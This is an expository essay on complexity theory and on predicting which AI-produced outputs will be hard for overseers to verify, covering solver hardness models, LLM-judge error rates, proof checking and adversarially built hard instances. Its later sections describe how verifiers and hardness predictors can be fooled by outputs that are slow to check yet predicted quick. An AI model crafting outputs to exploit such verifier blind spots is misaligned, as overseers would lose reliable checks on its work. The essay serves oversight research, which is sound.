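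One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs, exist in Minicrypt but not in Pessiland. In Minicrypt, Grouse can take such a function f, pick a random x, compute y = f(x), and ask Gauss for any input that f maps to y. Grouse already knows one solution, x. In Pessiland he can generate hard problems, but he can't solve them either.

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to reality, since as far as anyone knew the RSA cryptosystem was secure. No one has proved which world we live in. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the Computational Complexity blog, confirms that P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, and notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers that work fine on the problems people care about. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts the probability of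 P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow 3-SAT must be, and raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

### Using a solver to find its own mistakes

*If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) proves that if P ≠ NP, there is a procedure R that can find formulas on which a given polynomial-time SAT algorithm fails. R takes a length n, the code of a deterministic algorithm B for SAT, and a number a such that B always finishes within nᵃ steps on inputs of length n. R outputs at most three formulas, and for infinitely many n, B gives the wrong answer on at least one of them. For any fixed a, R runs in polynomial time.

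The proof uses B's own answers to find formulas that B gets wrong. It first turns B, which only outputs "yes" or "no", into an algorithm S that searches for a satisfying assignment. If B outputs "yes" on a formula, S sets one variable to false and then to true, and runs B on both resulting formulas. If B outputs "yes" on either, S continues with that one. If B outputs "no" on both, the three answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, and S outputs all three formulas. For example, if B wrongly output "yes" on the four-clause formula from the first section but was correct once x had a value, S would catch the error at the first step. S also checks any complete assignment it reaches, and a failed check reveals an error too. S therefore outputs "yes" only when it has found a valid assignment.

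R then writes down the statement "some satisfiable formula of length n exists for which S does not find an assignment". This is an NP statement. Its certificate is the formula with a satisfying assignment, and because S is fast, a checker can simply run it to confirm that it fails. R translates the statement into a SAT formula Φ and runs S on Φ. If P ≠ NP, S must fail on satisfiable formulas of infinitely many lengths, and for each of those lengths Φ is satisfiable. There are three possible outcomes:

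- S finds a contradiction in B's answers, and R outputs the formulas involved.
- S says "no" because B said "no" to Φ. Since Φ is satisfiable, B is wrong about Φ, and R outputs it.
- S finds an assignment for Φ. The assignment spells out a satisfiable formula on which S fails, so R runs S on that formula. Either S finds a contradiction, or B wrongly says "no" to the formula.

The theorem also covers solvers with a timeout, if the timeout is polynomial in the formula's length. Let B answer "yes" when the solver finds an assignment in time and "no" otherwise. If the solver is never wrong when it finishes, B errs only when the solver times out on a satisfiable formula. So for infinitely many lengths, the solver times out on at least one of R's formulas.

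Gutfreund and colleagues turn this into a statement about distributions. If P ≠ NP, then for each deterministic polynomial-time algorithm there is a samplable distribution on which it errs with probability at least 1/6, for infinitely many input lengths. For randomised algorithms, they get an error probability above 3% by assuming NP ≠ RP, meaning that efficient randomised algorithms that never wrongly answer "yes" can't solve every problem in NP. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raises this to just under 1/3, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve efficiently with a small chance of error on either answer.

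One consequence is that no single efficient heuristic for SAT can do well on every samplable distribution unless P = NP. Empirical hardness models similarly do poorly when the instances come from a new source, but the theorem doesn't explain those failures or predict their size.

### What the theorem doesn't give

The theorem is compatible with Heuristica, where hard instances are hard to find, because Gauss may take somewhat longer than Grouse there, while the theorem gives Grouse more time. R runs B on a formula much longer than n. If B takes nᵃ steps, R takes n raised to the power d·a², for some constant d, so when B takes n² steps, R may take n⁴ᵈ. Grouse can therefore always catch a Gauss whose method and time limit he knows, if he is willing to work longer than Gauss does.

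The theorem therefore doesn't show that P ≠ NP makes SAT hard on average. That would require a single polynomial-time distribution that is hard for every polynomial-time algorithm, including those that run longer than the sampler. Whether P ≠ NP implies this is a major open question, and Bogdanov and Trevisan review results showing that, under widely believed assumptions, several standard proof techniques can't settle it. Gutfreund and colleagues get a single distribution for all efficient algorithms by giving the sampler slightly more than polynomial time. The sampler picks a program at random from a slowly growing list, runs it, and uses the output as the formula. For any given algorithm, the list eventually includes a program that finds formulas the algorithm gets wrong.

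R also outputs its formulas without their answers. It can't identify which of the three formulas B got wrong, or even whether n is one of the lengths at which the method works. Gutfreund and colleagues call a procedure that outputs a formula together with a satisfying assignment that the algorithm misses a "dream-breaker". Dream-breakers exist if one-way functions do, but whether they follow from P ≠ NP alone was open when they wrote. The same gap, between generating hard instances and generating them with their solutions, separates Pessiland from Minicrypt.

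For someone who relies on a hardness model, the most important limit is that the theorem produces formulas on which the solver fails, but a predictor may flag every one of them correctly. The formula Φ, for instance, encodes a run of the search algorithm and probably looks nothing like an ordinary instance. Proving that a predictor must fail would require hard instances that look like easy ones.

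### Numbers that look alike

Composite numbers are a natural candidate. We can build two families of 600-digit numbers by multiplying pairs of random primes. In the easy family, one prime has perhaps a few dozen digits, while in the hard family both have about 300. The solver is the elliptic-curve method, a factoring algorithm whose running time depends mainly on the size of the smallest factor. Suppose it takes an hour on average for the easy family and far longer than anyone would wait for the hard family. Whoever makes these numbers knows the factors, since they chose the primes.

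The numbers have the same length, and a primality test only shows that they are all composite. Suppose that, for every test that runs within some budget, say one second, the share of hard numbers it flags exceeds the share of easy numbers it flags by at most ε. A hardness predictor that runs in one second is such a test. With ε = 0.01, a predictor that flags 90% of the hard numbers must also flag at least 89% of the easy ones. On an even mix of the two families, its accuracy is at most ½ + ε/2, or 50.5%. Better features or more training data cannot raise this limit, because it applies to every program that runs within the budget.

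A predictor that is allowed more computation can run the solver itself. The elliptic-curve method makes a series of independent random attempts, so its running time is roughly exponentially distributed. The following are the results for the two families when the predictor runs this method for a while and flags any number it hasn't factored.

| Budget | Easy numbers recognised | Accuracy on an even mix |
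|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.03% | 50.01% |
| 6 minutes | 9.5% | 55% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 82% |
| 3 hours | 95% | 98% |

So the families can be indistinguishable only to predictors that have much less time than the solver needs for the easy instances. The argument does not apply to a predictor that has as much time as the solver, because such a predictor can always use the trivial method.

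It also fails if the solver is poor. Suppose the solver uses trial division, which tries each prime in turn, and the short factors have 12 digits. There are about 38 billion primes below 10¹², so at ten million divisions a second the solver may need an hour. The elliptic-curve method finds such a factor in a fraction of a second, and a predictor that uses it will separate the families almost perfectly. But the user would then do better to replace the solver with the elliptic-curve method.

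The assumption that the families look alike is unproved, and it is stronger than the assumption that factoring is hard. Anyone who can factor the numbers can tell the families apart, but a quick test might also reveal the size of the smallest factor without finding it. Impagliazzo saw no theoretical reason even for the weaker assumption, that factoring is intractable, and attributed people's confidence in it to two decades of failed attempts to find a good method. That confidence is now lower. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that AI has not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption. But Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects some of the algorithms that AI finds to break deployed cryptosystems, and is virtually certain that AI companies already hold unpublished results of this kind, though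 he doesn't know the details. If factoring turned out to be easy, a better solver would handle both families and nobody would need to predict which numbers were slow, so the argument would need another pair of families.

A hardness model's features can also be nearly identical for two instances that some other fast program could tell apart. A SAT formula for factoring N describes a multiplication circuit and requires its output to equal N. For two numbers of the same length, the circuits are identical, and the formulas differ only in the clauses that fix the output bits. Before simplification, the formulas have the same number of variables and clauses and nearly the same graph. If a solver is much slower on one of them, features based on size and structure won't show the difference, so the model has to rely on probing.

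These results don't imply that formulas from ordinary sources hide their hardness. On random 3-SAT, features that take little time to compute do help predict runtime, and a chip designer has no reason to disguise a slow formula as a fast one. Even in the worst case, a timeout limits how much time a user loses. If easy instances take about an hour and hard ones practically forever, a user with no predictor can stop every run after three hours. This solves 95% of the easy instances and wastes three hours on each hard one. A perfect predictor could save at most those three hours per hard instance.

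## Predicting which AI outputs will be hard to verify

When an AI system (the producer) writes a program, a proof or an answer, a person or system (the overseer) has to decide whether to accept it. The overseer checks the output with a verifier, which can be a solver, a proof checker, another model or a human reviewer. If some outputs are much harder to check than others, the overseer could treat the verifier as a solver and the outputs as its instances, and train a hardness model to flag the hard ones before checking them.

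This proposal rests on four premises:

- The verifier stays the same, and someone can measure what each check costs.
- Features that are quick to compute carry information about that cost.
- Future outputs resemble the ones in the training data.
- The overseer has something useful to do with a flagged output.

A SAT solver's running time is easy to measure, and features that are quick to compute help predict it, at least for new instances from a source the model was trained on. Other verifiers vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

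### Missing verdicts and wrong verdicts

An output can resist verification because the check ends without a verdict, when it reaches the timeout or the verifier stops early, or because the check ends with the wrong verdict. Runtime models help only with missing verdicts. If a verifier accepts a flawed program after two seconds, a runtime model could have predicted that time correctly without giving any warning of the error.

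Predicting which checks will end without a verdict also requires different training data from predicting which verdicts will be wrong. An overseer can collect the first kind just by running the verifier and timing it. The second kind requires the right answer from another source, such as a careful expert. These trusted labels take the most effort to get for the outputs that are hardest to check.

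Flawed outputs that the judge accepts are also rare enough to make learning slow. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. If one output in ten is flawed and the overseer's judge has these error rates, about 4% of the outputs it accepts will be flawed. Experts who labelled 500 outputs would find only about 17 flawed ones that the judge had accepted, which is very few for fitting a model with dozens of features.

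### Stopping checks that won't finish

*Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) is probably the closest test of the proposal for missing verdicts. The verifier checks the robustness of image classifiers. For each image, it must either prove that no change of at most ε to the pixels makes the network misclassify the image, or find such a change.

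Their three verifiers all use branch and bound. A verifier first computes rough bounds on the network's outputs. If these don't settle the question, it picks a neuron that could be active or inactive, splits the problem into those two cases and computes tighter bounds for each. It repeats this for every unresolved case, so the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Each check had a ten-minute limit. Every ten seconds, a random forest estimated the probability that the check would time out, and the check stopped if that probability exceeded 99%. Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate forest for each verifier, collection of images and checkpoint. The most useful features described the search itself, such as how many cases the verifier had already bounded.

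On average over 11 collections, the forests caught 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the checks that would have finished, counting only checks that lasted longer than ten seconds. Total running time fell by 64%.

The saving is this large because checks that timed out used most of the processing time. On a collection of 500 images called Marabou, the verifier αβ-CROWN settled 193, and the other 307 used about 51 of the 52 hours. With the forests, it settled 192 in 2.5 hours. Much of that gain needs no prediction, because nearly every check either finished quickly or never finished. A ten-second timeout would have taken at most 1.4 hours, but it would have lost between 11 and 15 verdicts, while the forests lost only one.

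The overseer can give up some verdicts to save time by adjusting the probability at which a check stops. These are the results for the verifier VeriNet on 500 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs.

| Stop a check when the probability of a timeout exceeds | Hours | Images settled |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 40.3 | 279 |
| 99% | 19.5 | 279 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 268 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 233 |

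At 50%, VeriNet reached 84% of the verdicts in 4% of the time. That works well for estimating a network's overall robustness, but it is less useful to an overseer who has to decide about every output, because the unsettled images still need a decision.

The forests were trained on checks of the same network with the same verifier, so these results don't show whether they would work on a new network. They also need the verifier to run for at least ten seconds, so they are closer to predicting from the start of a run than from the output alone. Errors were common where the training data contained few checks that finished late. On Marabou, the forests for VeriNet stopped 53% of the checks that would have finished after the first ten seconds. Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict the running time itself, ten seconds into each check, but concluded that the results did not generalise well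 enough to be useful. The predictions were good on some collections and worse than always guessing the average on others.

### Programs whose proofs fail by accident

Programmers who want a proof that their code is correct can write it in a language such as Dafny or Verus, whose tools turn claims about the code into queries for an SMT solver. AI systems can write such code too. But the solver's response sometimes changes when someone renames a variable or reorders a few lines without changing the code's meaning.

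*Mariposa* (2023) measured this instability with more than three million queries, which took about 578 days of processor time. The queries came from 17,043 originals in six projects, and the most recent solver version tested was unstable on 2.6% of those originals. Solver upgrades often made projects less stable, so an overseer has to repeat such measurements after each upgrade, as with runtime models.

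A rate of 2.6% matters because a program passes only if all its queries do. If a program needs 100 queries and each has an independent 2.6% chance of being unstable, there is a 93% chance that at least one is. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports lower rates, between 0% and 1.4%, for several versions of two projects written in Verus. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance that at least one of 100 queries is unstable would be 26%.

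Slow queries are less stable than fast ones. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* changed only the order of the statements in each query. Among queries from a tool that checks whether programs can reach an error state, the solver Z3 was unstable on 8% of a random sample but 29% of the hard ones, where Z3 or a second solver had timed out.

Ordinary features, such as the number of clauses or the shape of the formula's graph, are the same for every order, so a model that uses only these can't predict which order will be slow. It could still learn that queries of a certain kind time out in, say, 40% of their orders.

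Such a prediction would be useful because the overseer can shuffle a flagged query and run it again, much as a solver restarts with a new seed. In one case from the same study, a query took nearly 16 minutes in its original order and almost no time in the best order. For hard error-state queries, always finding the best order could cut Z3's running time by up to 38% on average, though nobody knows how to find that order in advance.

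The overseer can also have the query repaired. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues trace 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to irrelevant context, meaning facts that the proof doesn't need, and their tool filters these out. A later tool, *Cazamariposas*, repairs 70% of unstable queries, and 87% of those repairs involve only one quantifier, a statement of the form "for all" or "there exists". For programs, then, it seems that an overseer can act on a flag.

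Runtime prediction for these solvers predates this work on instability. *Predicting SMT Solver Performance for Software Verification* (2017) combined the time and outcome of each run in one score. It added the time limit to the time taken if the solver answered "unknown", and twice the limit if the solver timed out or crashed. This penalises missing verdicts sensibly, but it counts every definite answer as a success, so it suits only solvers whose definite answers can be trusted.

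### When the verifier is a language model

A language model acting as a judge reads the output, usually writes out some reasoning, and nearly always gives a verdict, so the overseer mainly needs to know when that verdict will be wrong.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, all with known solutions. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often a range of models solved it. Judges rejected more of the correct answers on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent relation to how many wrong answers they accepted.

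The likely reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When their own solution is wrong, they reject a correct answer that differs from it. Among hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A model that predicts difficulty would flag good outputs that the judge may reject, but not bad outputs that it may accept. This is a problem for the proposal because accepting a bad output is usually the worse mistake.

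Which model produced an answer was a much better predictor of whether a judge would wrongly accept it. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. When strong models go wrong, an early mistake tends to lead to a coherent solution that looks right.

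Tests of computer programs show the same pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the standard tests for a set of programming problems with an extended set that catches more errors. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

An overseer therefore has to measure error rates again whenever the producer changes. Iyengar found that remeasuring can solve the problem for reward models, which score each answer and let the user set the pass mark. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models passed a stronger model's wrong answers more often than a weaker model's. After Iyengar adjusted the pass mark so that 90% of each producer's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance. But the adjustment needs trusted labels for the new producer, and pass-or-fail tests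 have no pass mark to adjust.

Among one producer's outputs, a simple signal can separate easier judgements from harder ones. *As Expected?* (2026) tested a model that judges whether an AI agent's actions had their expected effects, and used the outcome of each action to sort 300 cases into easy and hard. The judge was right on 202 of the 232 easy cases (87%) and 44 of the 68 hard ones (65%). However, only 24 of its 54 errors were in the hard group, so having a person review every hard case (23% of the total) would catch at most 44% of the errors.

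Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, and a majority vote over nine such calls accepted 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call did. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes.

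Judges seem to differ more on longer work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models grade the work of research and coding agents against lists of requirements. On average, the judges' sets of errors overlapped by only 16% for research and 21% for coding. Some judges accepted partial evidence, while others added requirements not on the list. In this setting, a predictor of errors has to be specific to the judge, just as a runtime model is specific to the solver.

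### Letting a judge abstain

A judge's confidence is an obvious feature, but it needs correcting. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) studied judges that pick the better of two outputs, and tried to guarantee that the judges agree with most people. A judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise a stronger and more expensive judge takes over, and if no judge is confident enough, the comparison gets no verdict.

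They set the threshold using about 500 comparisons that people had already labelled. They start with a very high threshold and lower it in small steps. At each step, they count how often the judge disagreed with people on the comparisons above the threshold, and compute a 90% confidence upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They keep the lowest threshold reached before this limit exceeds the target. For example, if the target is at most 10% disagreement and 100 labelled comparisons lie above the threshold, five disagreements are acceptable but six are too many.

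On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and judged 55.7% of the comparisons. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the comparisons but met the target in only 42% of the splits. Models tend to overestimate how likely people are to agree with them. Jung and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples from a different human annotator, and averaging the results.

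The comparisons that the judges skip go to people, who also find them harder. In a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on skipped comparisons, compared with 90.2% on the others.

The guarantee assumes that new comparisons come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues also tested it when the labelled and new outputs came from different models, and it still held more than 90% of the time. But they divided the models at random, so neither group was systematically stronger. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that outputs from a much stronger model would be a harder test.

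Another possible signal is how well an answer holds up under questioning. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defends an answer while another challenges it. Answers that withstood the challenge were 29 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the rest. The challenger could often spot a faulty step without knowing the subject, but it had more trouble when the answer rested on a confident false belief. Some challengers accepted any reply that sounded confident, so their approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

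### Outputs that carry their own proof

The overseer can also ask for a proof along with the output. This helps much less if the proof is in ordinary prose and the checker is a language model. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a model that checked prose proofs disagreed with GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, on 17 of them. The researchers inspected these by hand and found the checker wrong on 13. In 10 cases it had accepted a proof that left out an important step. A formal proof checker accepts a step only if the rules of the logic allow it, so it can't make this mistake unless it has a bug.

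A striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading one line per second without a break would take 197 days. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

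*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted the full proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, about ten times as much computing. A third reached its default step limit on 5 of the 175,187 source files and accepted them once the limit was raised. Two older checkers did not process the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions, so they neither accepted nor rejected it.

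A proof checker's time should usually be easier to predict than a solver's, because the checker follows steps that have already been found. There are exceptions, such as Green and colleagues' AI-written solver, which quickly produced proofs that were slow to check.

The work left for people was short but essential. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certification had to establish that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves this statement, and that the proof is valid. Programs can do everything on this list except judge whether the statement is the intended one. In ordinary notation, it is:

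if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and s is a complex number. Even this line contains a detail that needs an expert: it has to exclude s = 1, because the zeta function has no value there but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

There were good reasons to trust the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the published statement exactly. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* points out that two files contain everything the proof claims and the other 175,185 only support them.

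Accepting the proof still requires some trust in software and logic. It uses Lean's three standard axioms, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. None of this explains why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians still have to work out the new ideas in the proof.

Few outputs come with such a convenient statement. The specification of a payroll system might run to hundreds of pages. If the producer writes both the specification and the proof, the overseer still has to check the specification, probably by reading it.

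### Dividing a checking budget

Predictions matter most when the overseer can't check everything. Suppose it has 100 minutes to check three outputs. A check reveals any flaw if completed and nothing if interrupted, and the overseer accepts any output it hasn't checked. Each flawed output it accepts causes the same loss, L.

| Output | Predicted time | Chance of a flaw | Expected loss if unchecked |
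|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 2% | 0.02 L |
| B | 60 minutes | 10% | 0.10 L |
| C | 90 minutes | 30% | 0.30 L |

With no checks, the expected loss is 0.42 L. Checking A and B takes 70 minutes and leaves 0.30 L. Checking A and C takes exactly 100 minutes and leaves 0.10 L. This is the best possible result, since checking B and C would take 150 minutes. An overseer who used a hardness model only to avoid slow checks would choose A and B, and face three times the expected loss of choosing A and C.

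This choice depends on how likely each output is to be flawed, which a runtime model doesn't predict. Checking A and C is better than checking A and B only if C is more likely than B to be flawed. The overseer just has to rank the outputs correctly by their chance of being flawed, but that still requires past outputs with trusted labels.

Now suppose the check of C takes 270 minutes, three times as long as predicted. If the overseer starts with A, it finishes that check and then spends 90 minutes on C without finishing it, which leaves 0.40 L. If it starts with C, it finishes no checks and the full 0.42 L remains. With a correct prediction, it would have checked A and B and left 0.30 L.

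An overseer who only suspects that C will overrun should still check A and then C, unless the chance of an overrun is above 2/3. If that chance is q, checking A and then C avoids an expected loss of 0.02 L + 0.30 L × (1 − q), while checking A and B avoids 0.12 L. The two are equal at q = 2/3.

Iyengar found that prediction errors also did little harm in a planner that divides computing between generating and checking answers. On mathematics problems with a simulated verifier, the planner's largest error in predicting success rates averaged 11.1 percentage points. Its choices were only about half a point worse than the best choices in hindsight, because most of the error affected all the options equally.

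The overseer can do better still by watching the check as it runs. Suppose it can tell after 30 minutes of checking C whether C will overrun, much as Kaulen and colleagues' forests do for neural networks. It checks A, then starts on C. If C is going to overrun, it switches to B with exactly 60 minutes left. This plan leaves 0.10 L if C runs on time and 0.30 L if it doesn't, so it is never worse than planning to check A and B from the start.

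The overseer might also reject outputs that it can't check, but this has a drawback too. In Iyengar's data on real software problems, an AI agent's first attempt solved 32.5% of them. When a language model had to approve each attempt, that fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt.

Suppose rejecting a sound output causes a loss of 0.1 L. C has a 70% chance of being sound, so rejecting it unchecked has an expected loss of 0.07 L, compared with 0.30 L for accepting it. Rejecting B has an expected loss of 0.09 L, slightly less than accepting it. Accepting A is still better than rejecting it, with an expected loss of 0.02 L. If the overseer checks A and C and rejects B, the expected loss is 0.09 L. If the overseer checks A and B and rejects C, it is 0.07 L. The option to reject therefore makes it better to check B than C, even though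 C is the output most likely to be flawed.

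## Instances built to be hard or to mislead a predictor

The accuracy figures for hardness models come from instances that nobody designed to defeat the model. Someone could design an instance to be slow to solve or to make the model's prediction wrong. The greatest danger for an overseer is an instance that is slow to check but that the model predicts will be quick. Researchers have built slow instances and have misled models, but no published experiment appears to have done both at once against a model that predicts running time.

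### Searching for slow instances

Fravel and colleagues treat constructing a hard instance as an optimisation problem. They fix a solver and an instance size, and write each instance as a list of numbers. For SAT, the list has 3,000 entries, and each entry picks one literal in a formula with 200 variables and 1,000 three-literal clauses. An optimiser proposes a list, a decoder turns it into a formula, and the solver solves the formula. The optimiser then uses the running time to choose the next list. It requires no information about logic or how the solver works.

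Fravel and colleagues recommend starting with 20 optimisers from the public library Nevergrad and giving each two runs of 15,000 evaluations. The best two or three then get five runs of 100,000 evaluations each. Timings on a shared computing cluster are unreliable, so they timed all the final instances again on a single machine.

In the main SAT experiment, the search maximised the time taken by the fastest of three solvers. The best evolved formula took 12.0 seconds, whereas a typical random one takes about 0.01. Random sampling with the same number of evaluations found a formula that took 0.47 seconds at most, so the best evolved formula took 26 times as long. The 0.47-second formula had only 852 clauses because it came from a variant that could also drop clauses. The hardest random formula with all 1,000 clauses took 0.07 seconds, and the best evolved one took about 170 times as long.

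Fravel and colleagues also timed 498 SAT Competition formulas of at most this size. The easier of their own two hardest formulas took 11.1 seconds, longer than 78% of the competition formulas. Every competition formula that took at least as long came from one of seven crafted or generator-built families, whose formulas contain a hidden counting, equivalence or parity contradiction.

The gain was larger still in flow-shop scheduling, where every job passes through the same sequence of machines and the solver has to prove that no schedule finishes earlier. Each instance is a table of durations. With 10 jobs and 5 machines, the commercial solver CP Optimizer took 238.6 seconds on the hardest evolved instance and 4.5 seconds on the hardest of 100,000 random ones. The gain was much smaller on 20-node graphs, where the solver had to decide whether a round trip along the edges can visit every node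 exactly once. The hardest evolved graph was only 1.8 times as hard as the hardest random one.

If the solver makes random choices, the search can also produce instances that are harder with the random seeds it used than with others. One evolved travelling-salesman problem took 10 seconds with the seven seeds used during the search, but only 1.3 seconds with 23 new ones. Running the solver with fresh seeds removes that part of the hardness.

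These experiments used about 184,000 processor-hours in total, but Fravel and colleagues estimate that their recommended procedure needs only a few hundred to a few thousand per problem. Unlike Gutfreund and colleagues' procedure, it is not guaranteed to succeed.

### Whether the hardness carries over to other solvers

The table shows how long solvers that played no part in the search took on some of the evolved instances.

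| Instance | Solver in the search | Time | Other solver | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT formula | Fastest of three | 12.0 s | Kissat | 9.2 s |
| SAT formula | Fastest of three | 12.0 s | march | 0.63 s |
| Flow shop, 6 jobs, 4 machines | CP-SAT | 18.2 s | CP Optimizer | 0.33 s |
| Flow shop, 8 jobs, 4 machines | CP Optimizer | 7.24 s | CP-SAT | over 60 s |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs, 5 machines | CP Optimizer | 238.6 s | CP-SAT | over 600 s |

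The SAT formula was also slow for Kissat, as expected, since Kissat learns clauses like the solvers in the search. It was easy for march, which works differently. Fravel and colleagues then ran another search against four solvers, including both Kissat and march. On the hardest formula from that search, the fastest of the four took 1.36 seconds, more than 130 times as long as on a typical random formula. Using a more varied set of solvers made slow formulas harder to find, but not impossible.

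The hardness of the two larger flow-shop instances seems to have carried over from CP Optimizer to CP-SAT. But without CP-SAT's times on random instances of the same sizes, it's hard to know how much of that hardness comes from size alone.

### Hard instances chosen by a hardness model

A hardness model can guide the search for hard instances. In *Boosting as a Metaphor for Algorithm Design*, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and colleagues proposed generating test problems that are hard for an existing portfolio, so that designers would work on problems the portfolio couldn't yet handle.

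The 2014 survey by Leyton-Brown and colleagues describes the method. It starts with a random generator that produces instance x with probability D(x), and a hardness model that predicts a running time of H(x) for x. The aim is to draw instances with probability proportional to D(x)·H(x). A simple way is to generate a large batch and pick one instance from it with probability proportional to its predicted time. Suppose the model is perfect, and 99 instances in a batch of 100 take 1 second while one takes 1,000. Picking uniformly gives an average running time of 11 seconds. Weighting by predicted time gives the slow instance a 91% chance of being picked and raises the average to 910 seconds.

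If slow instances are very rare, the batch has to be very large to include enough of them. The researchers fit a second model, G, which predicts running time from the generator's settings alone. They choose settings in proportion to G, generate instances with them, and weight each instance by H/G. The factors of G cancel, so the final distribution is still D·H, but the batch contains many more slow instances. On combinatorial auctions, this raised mean hardness by up to a factor of 100.

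These instances take a long time to solve, and the model mostly predicts that they will. The method is poor at finding hard instances that the model wrongly predicts to be easy. If an instance takes 1,000 seconds but the model predicts 1 second, the method gives it the weight of an easy instance and will rarely select it.

### Hard instances from programs written by a language model

In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that output instances. Their system scores each instance by how badly a chosen algorithm does on it, stores the program with that score, and prompts the model to improve on a stored program. The researchers then simplified the best programs by hand and proved results about the instances.

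Most of their targets were fast algorithms that give imperfect answers, so a bad instance was one on which the algorithm gave a poor answer. For example, they found items that make a simple bin-packing rule use about 1.5 times as many bins as necessary when the items arrive in random order. The best earlier example had reached 1.3 times.

Their knapsack result concerns the running time of the Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm, which considers items one at a time and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and profit. The running time depends on the length of the list at every step. In the worst instances known before, an intermediate list was about twice as long as the final one. An ordinary numerical search reached a ratio of 1.93, while a program written by the language model reached 647. In the version refined by hand, the ratio grows faster than any polynomial in the number of items.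 This refutes the hope that the algorithm is always fast when the final list is short. The construction is general, so it also gives slow instances of any size, whereas Fravel and colleagues have to search again at each size.

### Making a selector choose wrongly

Hart, Renau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances*, tried to mislead an algorithm selector without slowing any algorithm down. Their selector chooses between two rules for packing items into bins in the order they arrive. Best fit puts each item into the fullest bin that has room, and first fit puts it into the earliest bin that has room. A neural network reads the list of item sizes and predicts which rule will pack better.

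Hart and colleagues trained one network on each of two data sets of 2,000 instances, DS2 with 120 items per instance and DS4 with 250. The DS2 network was right on 93.5% of its test instances, and the DS4 network on 95.5%.

The attack could change each item's size by at most one unit, where sizes run from 20 to 100 and a bin holds 150. A one-unit change can matter because items of 90 and 60 fill a bin exactly, but 90 and 61 don't fit together, and the extra bin affects where later items go. For each instance that the network classified correctly, Hart and colleagues first tried 500 random sets of changes. If none caused an error, they ran an evolutionary search for changes that raised the network's confidence in the wrong rule.

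| | DS2 | DS4 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances classified correctly at first | 1,984 | 1,954 |
| Random changes caused an error | 1,109 | 1,903 |
| Only the search caused an error | 293 | 29 |
| Neither caused an error | 582 | 22 |

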